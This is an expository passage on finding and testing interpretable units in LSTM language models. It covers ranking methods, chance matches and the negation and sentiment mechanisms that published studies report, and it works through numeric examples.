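If the reader already has a property in mind, a program can do the searching. Someone marks each token, for example with 1 from "not" to the end of the clause and 0 elsewhere, and the program ranks the units by how closely their activations follow the marks. The ranking depends on the measure. Here are units A and B from the discussion of colour scales, scored on "the film was not good" with "not" and "good" marked 1:

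| Unit | Mean at tokens marked 1 | Mean at tokens marked 0 | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5025 | 0.5010 | 0.0015 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.875 | −0.777 | 1.652 | 1.00 |

Correlation does not depend on the size of the changes, so unit A has a fairly high correlation of 0.54 although its activation barely changes. Its difference in means is far smaller than unit B's.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use the difference in means as a ranking method for transformers. For a property with several labels, such as past, present and future, they add up the differences:

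$$r_j = \sum_{z, z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the mean activation of unit $j$ over all words with label $z$, and the sum runs over pairs of labels. The method is very fast because it requires only averages, but opposite responses can cancel. Dalvi and colleagues show a unit that is strongly positive at the present-tense verb "Supports" and strongly negative at the past form "misappropriated". The mean activation of such a unit over all verbs could be near zero, like that of a unit that doesn't respond to verbs.

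Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, build two scores on it. A unit's saliency for a concept is the mutual information between them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its selectivity is the share of its total saliency that belongs to that concept:

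$$\text{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(i, j)}{\sum_{c} \text{saliency}(i, c)}$$

Suppose a unit has a saliency of 0.30 for negation and 0.10 for each of three other properties. Its selectivity for negation is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. If the researcher drops two of the other properties, the selectivity rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, although the unit hasn't changed. A selectivity score therefore means little without the list of properties used to compute it.

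Knauer and colleagues tested their scores on TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using emergency-department records with diagnoses as the concepts. Fewer than 1% of units were significantly salient and selective for a concept. That percentage is weak evidence about an LSTM trained on text, but their significance test is useful for other models too. They shuffle the records against the labels many times, count how often the shuffled data scores as high as the real data, and correct for the number of unit–concept pairs.

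For a recurrent network, shuffling the marks token by token would make the test too easy to pass. A unit's activations tend to be similar at neighbouring tokens, and the marks for something like a negated clause also tend to come in runs. Shuffling breaks up these runs, so the shuffled scores come out too low. Exchanging the marks of whole sentences of equal length would preserve the runs.

### Ranking by the weights of a sparse classifier

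Scoring each unit separately can fill the top of the list with near-copies of one unit. A classifier considers all the units together. Dalvi and colleagues trained one to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the recorded activations. They minimised

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the correct label for word $x_i$ and $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights. The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes weights to zero, which leaves fewer units to inspect. The $\lambda_2$ penalty makes the classifier share weight among units that carry the same information, where it might otherwise pick one arbitrarily. The units with the largest absolute weights go to the top of the ranking.

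In one study, the number of units that together held 25% of the weight for a label varied greatly. There were only a couple for the names of months and fewer than 10 for the full stop, but several dozen for nouns, verbs or adjectives. A plot of one or two units is therefore much more likely to capture "month" than "noun".

The ranking separates informative units from less informative ones. With all units, the classifier labelled 93.5% of English words correctly. When all but the top 10% of units were set to zero, it got 69.8%, compared with 15.8% when only the bottom 10% were kept. But when Dalvi and colleagues retrained the classifier on the bottom 10% alone, it reached 80.6%, so even the lowest-ranked units carried a lot of information about parts of speech. Giving each word its most frequent label already gets 91.6%, so a unit with a large weight may be responding to particular words rather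 than to grammar.

A weight's size also depends on the scale of its unit. Du and colleagues warn that weights in linear models can be unreliable when the inputs have different scales. An LSTM cell value that reaches 10 needs only a tenth of the weight of one that reaches 1 to have the same effect, so ranking units by raw weight would undervalue it. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before training fixes this, as long as units that hardly vary are left out.

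Antverg and Belinkov found two more problems, using multilingual BERT, a transformer with 768 units per layer. One is that people usually check a ranking by how well a classifier does with the top units alone, which mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. In some of their 156 test cases, one classifier did better with units in random or even worst-first order than another did with its own best-first order.

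The other problem is that a classifier can predict a property from units that the network doesn't use for it. To check, they shifted the chosen units towards their typical values for a different label and counted how often the model's predicted word changed in that respect alone, as when "makes" becomes "made". Ranking units by the difference in means had usually done worse than the other rankings in the classifier tests, but here it mostly did best. For English tense in layer 2, it produced the intended change in 38% of predictions with 30 units shifted, while the ranking by classifier weights needed 60 units to reach 39%.

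Knauer and colleagues also found that sparse classifiers missed the most selective pairs of units and concepts, and they recommend an exhaustive search. For one recurrent layer, scoring every unit separately takes so little compute that it is usually worth doing.

### Ranking by the damage that removal does

The last method, ablation, is to set each unit to zero in turn, measure how much worse the network does, and plot the units whose removal hurts performance most. It needs a score for the network but no labels for individual tokens, and it can find a few important units that are easy to overlook by eye. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used ablation in a study of how an LSTM tracks whether a noun is singular or plural. They found that two units largely handle this information over long distances, and that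 units which track syntactic structure partly control them.

Dalvi and colleagues used ablation to check another ranking, which needs no annotation. They trained three networks on different data and scored each unit in one network by its highest correlation with any unit in the other two. Units with close matches in the other networks are probably important to the task. In their translation networks, removing the top 50 units (2.5% of the total) lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Several of the top units tracked the position of the word in the sentence.

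Removing units in order of their part-of-speech ranking did less damage, so a unit can be a good choice for a plot about grammar without being among the most important for translation.

Removing units one at a time misses those whose work other units can do. In most of their test cases, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's error rate. A ranking by single removals would have put all of those units near the bottom, including any that track the property of interest. A large drop in performance also doesn't show what the unit does, so the plot still has to be read.

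### How many units match by luck

All these methods pick the best of many candidates, and with enough candidates some will fit by chance. Suppose each unit is on or off at each token, like an independent coin flip, and each token in a ten-token sentence has a yes/no label. A unit matches all ten labels with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A layer of 4,096 units would have an expected $4096/1024 = 4$ perfect matches, and a 98% chance of at least one. Allowing up to one mistake raises the expected number to 44.

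If units behaved like coin flips, adding a second ten-token sentence would make a perfect match by chance unlikely. A unit would have to match 20 labels, and the expected number of perfect matches would fall to $4096/2^{20}$, or about 0.004.

Chance matches are harder to rule out with real units because these units hold their values from token to token. Suppose every unit switches exactly once in each ten-token sentence, at a random point and in a random direction. There are nine places to switch and two directions, so there are 18 possible patterns. If the annotation also switches once, as it does when "not" negates the rest of the sentence, one unit in 18 will match it by chance, on average.

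| Ten-token sentences | Lucky matches, coin-flip units | Lucky matches, units that switch once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 228 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.000004 | 0.7 |
| 4 | less than 0.000001 | 0.04 |

If the units are correlated, the expected numbers in the table stay the same, though the chance matches would come in clusters. Searching for more properties increases the expected numbers. Someone who tries 20 different annotations on one sentence should expect 80 perfect matches among coin-flip units. Users of the interactive tool LSTMVis can also be misled by chance matches if they stop at the first marked passage.

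Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell is probably not a chance match, since long runs of activation that begin and end at quotation marks are hard to produce by accident. A count of how often the cell's activation matched the quotations over the whole test text would settle the question, but they give none and show only selected passages.

### Units that change their meaning with the corpus

More sentences help only if they are varied enough. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the same unit seemed to mean different things in different corpora. They studied one vector per sentence from the final layer of BERT, a transformer, so this is not a finding about LSTMs.

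The sentences that activated unit 221 most followed a different pattern in each corpus. Those from questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Looking at only one corpus would have suggested a clear but wrong label for the unit.

Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a unit or was a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units and 14% of the random draws. Across four corpora, the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns. The two people also found patterns in 82% of random directions, which are random weighted sums of all the units. So in this experiment, a clear pattern was not evidence that a single unit had a special role.

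Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to be alike. Each corpus covers a small region of the space, so the extremes differ between corpora. People are also quick to see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

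Some associations did hold across corpora. For each pair of a unit and a common token, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of pairs in any single corpus and for 1.9% in all four, far more than chance would give.

Single units may be more meaningful in an LSTM than in BERT. An LSTM's gates scale each cell value separately, so one unit can store or clear something independently of the others, while a random mixture of units has no gate of its own. The experiment on BERT can't show how much difference this makes. Many of the LSTMs in the plotting literature were trained on only one kind of text, which makes it easy to test a unit on too narrow a sample.

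### Checking a chosen unit

The easiest way to guard against chance matches is to choose units on one set of sentences and test them on another. The annotation rules and the threshold for counting a unit as "on" have to stay the same for both sets, because adjusting them to the new sentences could produce chance matches again. A unit that matched the annotation on 98% of tokens in the first set and 70% in the second probably matched the first set partly by chance.

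A second corpus tests whether a unit's label holds beyond the text used to choose it. A negation unit chosen on film reviews could be tested on news reports or novels, as long as they contain plenty of negation. The new text should be of a kind the network can handle. A network trained only on *War and Peace* may fail on program code even if its quotation cell is correctly labelled.

An untrained network of the same size, with random weights, gives a baseline. The same program searches for its best unit on the same annotated text. If the best unit scores 0.80 in the trained network and 0.75 in the untrained one, training explains little of the match. This baseline is more realistic than random guessing, because units with random weights still respond differently to different words and carry values forward. The untrained network has to start with the same gate biases as the trained one did.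 If its forget-gate biases are lower, its units forget faster and the comparison overstates the effect of training.

A classifier needs its own control because it can memorise words. Antverg and Belinkov use one that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which gives each word a random label and subtracts the classifier's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang call this difference "selectivity". It describes a classifier and is unrelated to the selectivity that Knauer and colleagues measure, which is a share of a unit's saliency.

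## Reading negation in the plots

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Polarities of Tweets by Composing Word Embeddings with Long Short-Term Memory*, trained an LSTM with 60 units to classify tweets as positive or negative. They then trained a second one with only two units, so they could plot its entire hidden state across "not good" and "not bad" without having to choose units. Their account of negation is unusually specific and assigns separate roles to the input gate and the forget gate.

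### Two units and four short texts

The training data were 1.6 million tweets, half labeled positive and half negative according to their emoticons. Individual words and phrases had no labels, so the network had to learn the effect of "not" from labels on whole tweets. Each word entered the LSTM as a vector of 25 numbers, which training adjusted along with the other weights. Unlike in a standard LSTM, the gates also take the cell state as an input, and the hidden state is the output gate times the cell state, with no $\tanh$.

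A hidden state with two units can be drawn as a point on a plane instead of a heat map. Wang and colleagues did this with one unit on each axis and a dotted line separating the positive side from the negative side. Arrows show how the point moves at each word. The network put all four of their test texts ("good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad") on the correct side of the line. The arrow for "good" points one way when it is the first word and the opposite way when it follows "not". The same happens with "bad". Without the arrows, a plot of the state after "good" would show where the state ended up but not which way the word had moved it.

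To explain the reversal, they looked at the gates and the cell state and found three things:

1. The cell state has a positive direction and a negative direction, nearly at right angles to each other. The word "not" has a large component along both.
2. The hidden state after "not" closes the input gate at the next word, so "good" or "bad" adds very little to the cell.
3. The forget gate responds to the combination of "not" and the new word. At "good" it erases the positive part of what "not" stored and keeps the negative part. At "bad" it does the reverse.

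The word after "not" mostly decides which half of the stored material is kept. Suppose cell P stores positive sentiment, cell N stores negative sentiment, the output gate is fully open, and the prediction is P − N.

| Text so far | Input gate | Forget gate (P, N) | P | N | P − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.90 | no effect | 0.81 | 0.09 | +0.72 |
| bad | 0.90 | no effect | 0.09 | 0.81 | −0.72 |
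| not | 0.90 | no effect | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| not good | 0.05 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.73 | −0.61 |
| not bad | 0.05 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.13 | +0.61 |

The candidate values for cells P and N are 0.9 and 0.1 at "good", 0.1 and 0.9 at "bad", and 0.9 for both at "not". "Good" raises the prediction by 0.72 when it is the first word and lowers it by 0.61 when it follows "not". Both gates are necessary. If the input gate stayed at 0.90 when "good" followed "not", P would be 0.89 and N would be 0.82, and the network would classify the phrase as slightly positive.

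The invented cell in the first section worked differently. It stored something at "not" and displayed it at "good" by opening its output gate. Both mechanisms would give a negative answer, so a reader could not tell them apart from a plot of the prediction alone. Wang and colleagues write that there are many possible ways for an LSTM to produce the change.

A forget gate can only scale each unit separately, which limits where the two directions can lie. If the positive direction were (1, 1) and the negative direction (1, −1), which are also at right angles, "not" would store their sum, (2, 0). Erasing the positive part should leave (1, −1), but no forget gate can turn a 0 into −1. The mechanism works cleanly only if each direction lies mostly along its own unit. This probably happens more easily in a network with two units, and the experiment doesn't show that it happens in the 60-unit network.

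The four texts also lack a control such as "very good", so the input gate might close after any word, not only after "not". Wang and colleagues would need a longer phrase, such as "not a very good film", to show whether the gate stays closed until the sentiment word arrives and what happens to it afterwards.

### The full-size network still gets a third of phrases wrong

To measure how well the networks handle negation in general, Wang and colleagues put a negation in front of each of the 1,000 most frequent positive words and the 1,000 most frequent negative words in their training data. They tested three classifiers on these phrases. The middle column below gives accuracy on the ordinary test set of 359 hand-labelled tweets. The naive Bayes figure in that column comes from an earlier study.

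| Classifier | Ordinary tweets | Generated negation phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on words and word pairs | 82.7% | 32.98% |
| Simple recurrent network | 86.4% | 52.00% |
| LSTM, 60 units | 87.2% | 64.85% |

The LSTM beat the simple recurrent network by 0.8 percentage points on ordinary tweets, or about three tweets out of 359, but by nearly 13 points on the negation phrases. Two networks can therefore score almost the same on an ordinary test set even when they handle "not" very differently.

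If half of the phrases should be positive and half negative, always giving the same answer would score 50%. The simple recurrent network barely beats that. Naive Bayes does much worse because it adds up evidence from separate words and pairs of words, and only 37.6% of the phrases occurred in the training text. When it hasn't seen a pair, a strongly positive word will usually outweigh "not". Wang and colleagues call 37.6% a theoretical upper bound for classifiers of this type, but one that called every phrase negative would get half of them right.

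The LSTM's 64.85% accuracy is well above chance on a set that includes many phrases it had never read, but it still gets about 700 of the 2,000 phrases wrong, or about one in three. A plot of "not good" with a clean reversal therefore shows a case that works. Plots of negation should also include some of the failures, because a unit that reverses in both the successes and the failures can't account for the difference between them.

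The two-unit network is weaker still. Cutting the hidden layer to two units reduced performance on the ordinary test set by about 7%, which puts its accuracy at 80% or 81%. That is about the same as the 80.9% Wang and colleagues list for a neural model that adds up word vectors and ignores word order. They don't give the two-unit network's score on the 2,000 negation phrases, so the negation accuracy they report belongs to a different network from the one that shows the mechanism most clearly.

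Some of the failures may come from how the test is scored. It appears to count a phrase as correct only when "not" reverses the word's polarity, and people don't always read negation that way. For *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016) collected human ratings of 3,207 words and phrases. Annotators picked the most positive and most negative item from each set of four. An item's score was the share of "most positive" choices minus the share of "most negative" ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Negation lowered positive words by 0.926 on average and raised negative words by 0.791, but reversing the sign of the original word's score fitted the ratings poorly. For example, "never better" scored 0.666, higher than "better" at 0.486. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2014)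 had already found that the usual simple rules estimate the sentiment of negated phrases badly. A strongly negative word may end up near neutral after "not", so neither answer is clearly wrong. But people nearly always lower their rating of a positive word after a negation (264 of 265 pairs), so ambiguous phrases are unlikely to account for most of the LSTM's errors.

Training also changed how the network represents negation words. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, Wang and colleagues found "not", "no", "n't", "never" and "Not" in the 20 whose vectors moved furthest during training. The starting vectors, which were based on the words that appear near each word in text, had placed negation words close to other adverbs. These changes fit the idea that "not" acquired its double polarity from the sentiment labels. However, "I", "this" and "for" are also in the top 20, so a large change is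 not specific to words that matter for negation.

### Sixty units at once

Li and colleagues kept all 60 units but gave up the step-by-step explanation. They trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with human ratings for every sentence and for each of their 215,154 phrases. These ratings gave the network direct feedback on phrases like "not good", which Wang and colleagues' network never received.

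The heat maps of final states show fairly clearly that intensifiers such as "a lot", "so much" and "incredibly" strengthen the values of a few units. Li and colleagues describe the negation patterns as less clear, but they box some units on the plot that consistently switch between positive and negative values.

A few consistent reversals among 60 units could be due to chance. If signs flipped at random, about two units would flip in all five phrase pairs, so the boxed units need testing on some of the many other phrases in the treebank. The intensifier plots offer a partial control, because a unit that reverses for both "not good" and "incredibly good" isn't responding to negation.

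If a unit is positive at "good" and negative at "bad", handling negation should move it down from "good" to "not good" and up from "bad" to "not bad". A reversal in the first pair alone could occur without the network having learned negation, because "not" might shift the unit by a fixed amount whatever comes next. Such a unit could go from 0.3 at "good" to −0.3 at "not good", but it would then go from −0.3 at "bad" to −0.9 at "not bad". Telling the two cases apart requires all four phrases, the same set that Wang and colleagues used in their plane.

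Li and colleagues also plotted words and phrases in two dimensions with t-SNE. As expected, "not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words. "Not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, and Li and colleagues see the same asymmetry in the heat maps. They conclude that the network doesn't apply one fixed transformation for "not" and that it captures subtle differences between words.

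### Why "not bad" might lie near "bad"

They explain the asymmetry by markedness, a linguistic idea about pairs of opposites. The unmarked member of a pair is the default. It is usually more common and more positive, and it gives the scale its name. For example, "good" is unmarked and "bad" is marked, because "How good was the film?" leaves the answer open, while "How bad was the film?" suggests that it was bad.

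Fraenkel and Schul (2008), in *The meaning of negated adjectives*, argue that because of markedness, "not good" should be closer to "bad" than "not bad" is to "good". The marked word, "bad", mainly means the opposite of "good", so negating "good" leads almost directly to "bad". The unmarked word, "good", has a broader meaning of its own, so negating "bad" doesn't lead all the way to "good".

They tested this on Hebrew speakers, who rated how similar a negated adjective was to its opposite on a scale from 0 to 20. For pairs with a middle ground, such as hot and cold, the average rating was 11.26 when the negated word was unmarked and 10.26 when it was marked. For either/or pairs, such as dead and alive, the difference was not significant. In another experiment, 80 students made decisions such as whether to hire a gardener described as "thorough", "not thorough", "careless" or "not careless".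 The effect of markedness was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. So the effect in humans seems to be real but small.

Another possible cause is politeness, which Mazzarella and Gotzner tested in two experiments in *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening*. Calling something "not interesting" can be a tactful way to call it boring, and people have less need for tact when they mean something good. In the experiments, the asymmetry seemed to depend on whether the adjective was positive or negative, not on how much offence it might cause.

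Neither explanation quite fits the position of "not bad" on the t-SNE map. Markedness predicts that "not bad" is less positive than "good", so mildly positive or neutral. The ratings that Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected support this. "Not" lowered positive words by 0.959 on average and raised negative ones by 0.735. Negating a word at 0.556, their score for "good", would lower it to about −0.40. Negating a word at −0.556 would raise it to about +0.18, so people would rate the negated phrase slightly positive.

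The asymmetry on the map could also arise without any understanding of negation, let alone of markedness. "Not" probably appears more often in negative phrases than in positive ones, so a network could learn to treat it as a mildly negative word in its own right. Adding it to either "good" or "bad" would then give a negative phrase. In the two-unit network, "not bad" came out positive, but that network had different training data and a different kind of label, so the two results don't contradict each other. To rule out this explanation, one has to separate the contribution of "not" itself from the effect of combining it with the next word.

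### Scoring the combination

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed a method for this called contextual decomposition. It works on an LSTM that has already been trained and doesn't change it. The user picks a phrase in the text, and the method splits every hidden state and cell state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the part that comes only from the chosen phrase, and $\gamma$ is everything that involves other words. Both start at zero, and the method updates them at each token alongside the LSTM.

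The LSTM's equations mix the phrase's contribution with that of the rest of the text in two places, which makes them hard to separate. The first is inside the sigmoid and $\tanh$ functions, which apply to sums. If the phrase contributes 1.0 to a sum and the rest of the text contributes −0.5, then $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$, but there is no obvious way to divide 0.462 between them. Murdoch and colleagues add the contributions in every possible order and average the results. If the phrase comes first, it adds $\tanh(1) - \tanh(0) = 0.762$. If it comes second, it adds $\tanh(0.5) - \tanh(-0.5) = 0.924$. Its share is the average, 0.843. The rest of the text gets −0.381, and the two shares sum to 0.462.

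The second place is where gates multiply things. Once each gate is a sum of shares, the product of the forget gate and the old cell state expands into separate terms:

$$f_t \odot c_{t-1} = (f^{\text{in}}_t + f^{\text{out}}_t) \odot (\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1})$$

The share $f^{\text{in}}$ comes from the phrase and the gate's constant, and $f^{\text{out}}$ comes from the other words. Only $f^{\text{in}}_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ counts towards the phrase, and the other three terms go into $\gamma$. The input gate times the candidate expands in much the same way. The output gate stays whole, because splitting it didn't improve the results.

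After the last token, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output weights gives the phrase's score. In a positive/negative classifier, the difference between the scores for the two classes gives a single number, which is above zero if the phrase pushes the prediction towards positive. The interaction between "not" and the words it negates is then

$$\text{interaction} = s(\text{not good}) - s(\text{not}) - s(\text{good})$$

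where $s$ is the score of each phrase. This is zero if the two scores just add up. The forget-gate mechanism from the two-unit network would show up here. When "good" makes the forget gate erase something that "not" stored, the corresponding term involves both words, so it belongs to the phrase "not good" but to neither word alone.

The next table compares two invented networks. In both, "not" scores −1.5, "good" scores +1.0 and "bad" scores −1.0.

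| Network | Phrase | Score of phrase | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | not good | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed push | not bad | −2.5 | 0 |
| Partial reversal | not good | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Partial reversal | not bad | −0.5 | +2.0 |

Both networks give both phrases a negative score, so either could produce a map that places "not bad" among the negative words. The interaction distinguishes the networks, because in the second one "not" does raise the score of "bad", though not enough to make the phrase positive.

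Murdoch and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM with 168 units, trained on the positive/negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They searched the treebank's training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that started with a negation, using a list of 11 words such as "not", "never" and "lacks". They used the treebank's labels to sort these phrases into positive ones, such as "isn't a bad film", and negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". They then plotted the interaction scores of both groups and, for comparison, those of all phrases of fewer than five words.

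The two groups were clearly separate, and both lay towards the outer edges of the overall distribution. Negation therefore produces some of the strongest interactions in this network, and they go in opposite directions depending on what follows the negation, which a fixed push can't produce. Interactions computed with leave-one-out, a simpler method that replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in the prediction, separated the groups less well, with a noticeable overlap around zero.

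This is much better evidence than a heat map of a few phrases, because it covers every negation that the search found and the treebank's annotators chose the labels without reference to the network's units. But Murdoch and colleagues plot the distributions without saying how many phrases fell on the wrong side, and the phrases come from the network's training data. Wang and colleagues' generated phrases are a harder test of whether an LSTM has learned a general rule, because most were new to their network, and a third of its answers were wrong.

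The scores are reasonable but not exact, and they also depend on choices in the method, such as averaging over orders and assigning the constants. Murdoch and colleagues checked the scores for single words against the weights of a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights are easy to interpret. The correlation was 0.76 on the treebank, where the next best method reached 0.72. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses it was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an older method.

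Contextual decomposition gives one number per phrase and doesn't identify the units responsible. But $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ have a value for every unit at every token, so they can be plotted like any other activation. For the phrase "not", a unit's $\beta$ curve shows how much of its activation comes from "not" alone, and its $\gamma$ curve shows the rest. Plotting both would usefully supplement the usual plot of $h$, which shows only their sum. The equations would have to be derived again for a GRU, since this version relies on the LSTM's separate cell state. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines a GRU trained on Yelp reviews and finds that "not" shifts the whole state for several tokens, which single-unit plots could easily miss.

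## Reading changes of sentiment within a text

A negation affects a word or phrase, but the sentiment of a review can also change partway through. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", "though" links two clauses with opposite sentiments. Linguists call such sentences concessive. The network has to combine the two sentiments into one, and a plot of its hidden state can show when the second starts to affect the first.

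Li and colleagues plotted heat maps for two concessive sentences of opposite sentiment, one ending in "interesting" and the other in "boring", with a row for the difference between them. They considered two ways their 60-unit LSTM might handle "though". It could store the word and give the second clause the same sentiment as the first, or the clauses could compete and the stronger one could dominate. In the first case, the difference between the sentences should be as large at the end as it was after the first clause. In the plot, the difference shrinks when the network reads the last words, so Li and colleagues favour competition.

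The shrinking is real evidence against the first idea, but it doesn't show that the network does anything special at "though". Suppose a unit simply adds up the sentiment of the words, with −0.8 for "hate", +0.8 for "like", +0.5 for "interesting" and −0.5 for "boring":

| | after "hate" or "like" | after "though the plot is" | after the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate the movie though the plot is interesting | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
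| I like the movie though the plot is boring | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Absolute difference | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

This invented unit does not respond to "though" and still produces the pattern. Replacing "though" with "and" in both sentences would be a useful control, because any effect of "though" itself should disappear from the plot. Forgetting could also reduce the difference, but it would start earlier, during the words the two sentences share.

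Many units stayed close to zero throughout, so the two sentences differed in only a few units, which leaves fewer to plot. Li and colleagues suggest that answering a single question, such as whether a text is positive, needs few units, which may be why larger networks don't always do better at it.

They also made a t-SNE map of the final states of whole sentences and found an asymmetry. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the state towards the negative region, but adding a positive clause to "I hate the movie" hardly moved it. They connect this to the asymmetry of negation, where "not bad" stayed near the negative words. A simpler explanation is that "hate" is a stronger word than "like", so a mild clause is less likely to outweigh it. Starting from "I love the movie" would make the comparison fairer, and human ratings of the same sentences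 would show whether the asymmetry is a mistake or matches how people read them.

### When an importance map contradicts the prediction

Activation plots show what a unit's value is, but not how much each word contributes to the answer. For that, Li and colleagues drew importance maps, which they call saliency maps. If $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $e$ is one coordinate of a word's vector, the importance of that coordinate is

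$$\left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e} \right|$$

This is how fast the score would change if the coordinate changed slightly. They computed it for a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. On the positive/negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, these classified 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% of sentences correctly.

For "I hate the movie", all three maps highlight "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM's map highlights almost nothing else. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the LSTM's map highlights the first clause, the bidirectional LSTM's highlights parts of both clauses, and the simple network's highlights only "the plot is interesting".

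The simple network classifies the sentence as very negative, although the map suggests a positive classification. When Li and colleagues gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore be responsible for the negative classification, even though it has almost no importance on the map.

They suggest that a first derivative is too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear network. The approximation can fail when a unit saturates. Suppose that "hate" contributes $\tanh(-3) = -0.995$ to the score and "interesting" contributes $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$. The total is −0.533, so the sentence is negative because of "hate". But the slope of $\tanh$ is 0.010 at −3 and 0.786 at 0.5, so the map would show "interesting" as about 80 times as important as "hate". Because $\tanh$ is nearly flat at −3, making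 "hate" slightly stronger or weaker would barely change the score, although removing the word would raise it from −0.533 to 0.462.

Like the absolute differences in their heat maps, the importance scores lose the sign of the effect. An activation plot is more useful in a case like this, because it would clearly show a unit that had stayed near −1 since the word "hate", even if its curve were flat.

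### A single unit that tracks sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks sentiment in a network trained without sentiment labels, unlike the networks of Li and colleagues. They trained it only to predict the next byte (one character, in plain English text) of Amazon product reviews. The training data were 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes, and one pass through them took a month on four graphics cards.

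The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. This variant lets the current byte rescale the old hidden state before the gates use it:

$$m_t = (W_{mx} x_t) \odot (W_{mh} h_{t-1})$$

The vector $m_t$ then replaces $h_{t-1}$ in the equations for the gates and the candidate, and the rest of the LSTM stays the same. Recomputing the gates from the weights therefore requires computing $m_t$ first. Radford and colleagues chose this design because it learned faster than a standard LSTM in their trials.

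They found the unit as follows:

1. They ran the trained network over each labelled review and kept the cell state after the last byte, squeezed by $\tanh$.
2. They trained a logistic regression on these 4,096 numbers to predict whether the review was positive, with an L1 penalty (the $\lambda_1$ term in Dalvi and colleagues' formula).
3. They noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, as OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) recounts, and that one unit predicted the sentiment well by itself.

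Newlines matter when repeating these plots because they separated one review from the next in the training file. Radford and colleagues replaced the newlines in their test texts with spaces so that the network would not reset its state in the middle of a review.

They tested the unit on full-length IMDB film reviews. Its values at the end of each review formed two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive reviews. A single threshold between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. A strong classifier based on words and short word sequences, trained directly on the labels, scored 91.87%.

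The best-known plots colour each character of a review by the unit's value, from red for negative to green for positive. Strong words such as "best" and "horrendous" cause large shifts. The value can also change where there is no sentiment word. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. OpenAI reports such large updates at the ends of phrases and sentences without explaining them. Perhaps the sentiment is still uncertain at "lost", because the text could continue in another way, and the end of the sentence resolves it.

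The published plots show six reviews drawn at random from 100 "high contrast" ones, so they show the unit at its clearest. A plot of an ordinary review may look much paler. The accuracy on IMDB is better evidence because it covers both clear and unclear reviews.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. With the unit at +1 it wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1 it wrote complaints about broken or badly fitting products. All the negative reviews contained negative sentences, but some also contained praise, and one began "Great little item." Radford and colleagues think this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They print about a dozen samples and don't count how often the sentiment came out as intended, so the experiment shows that the unit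 affects the text but not how reliably.

The researchers say it is an open question why sentiment ends up in one unit. Knowing whether a review is positive helps to predict its next words, which would explain why the network learned sentiment at all. They suggest that the LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage a concept to line up with a single unit.

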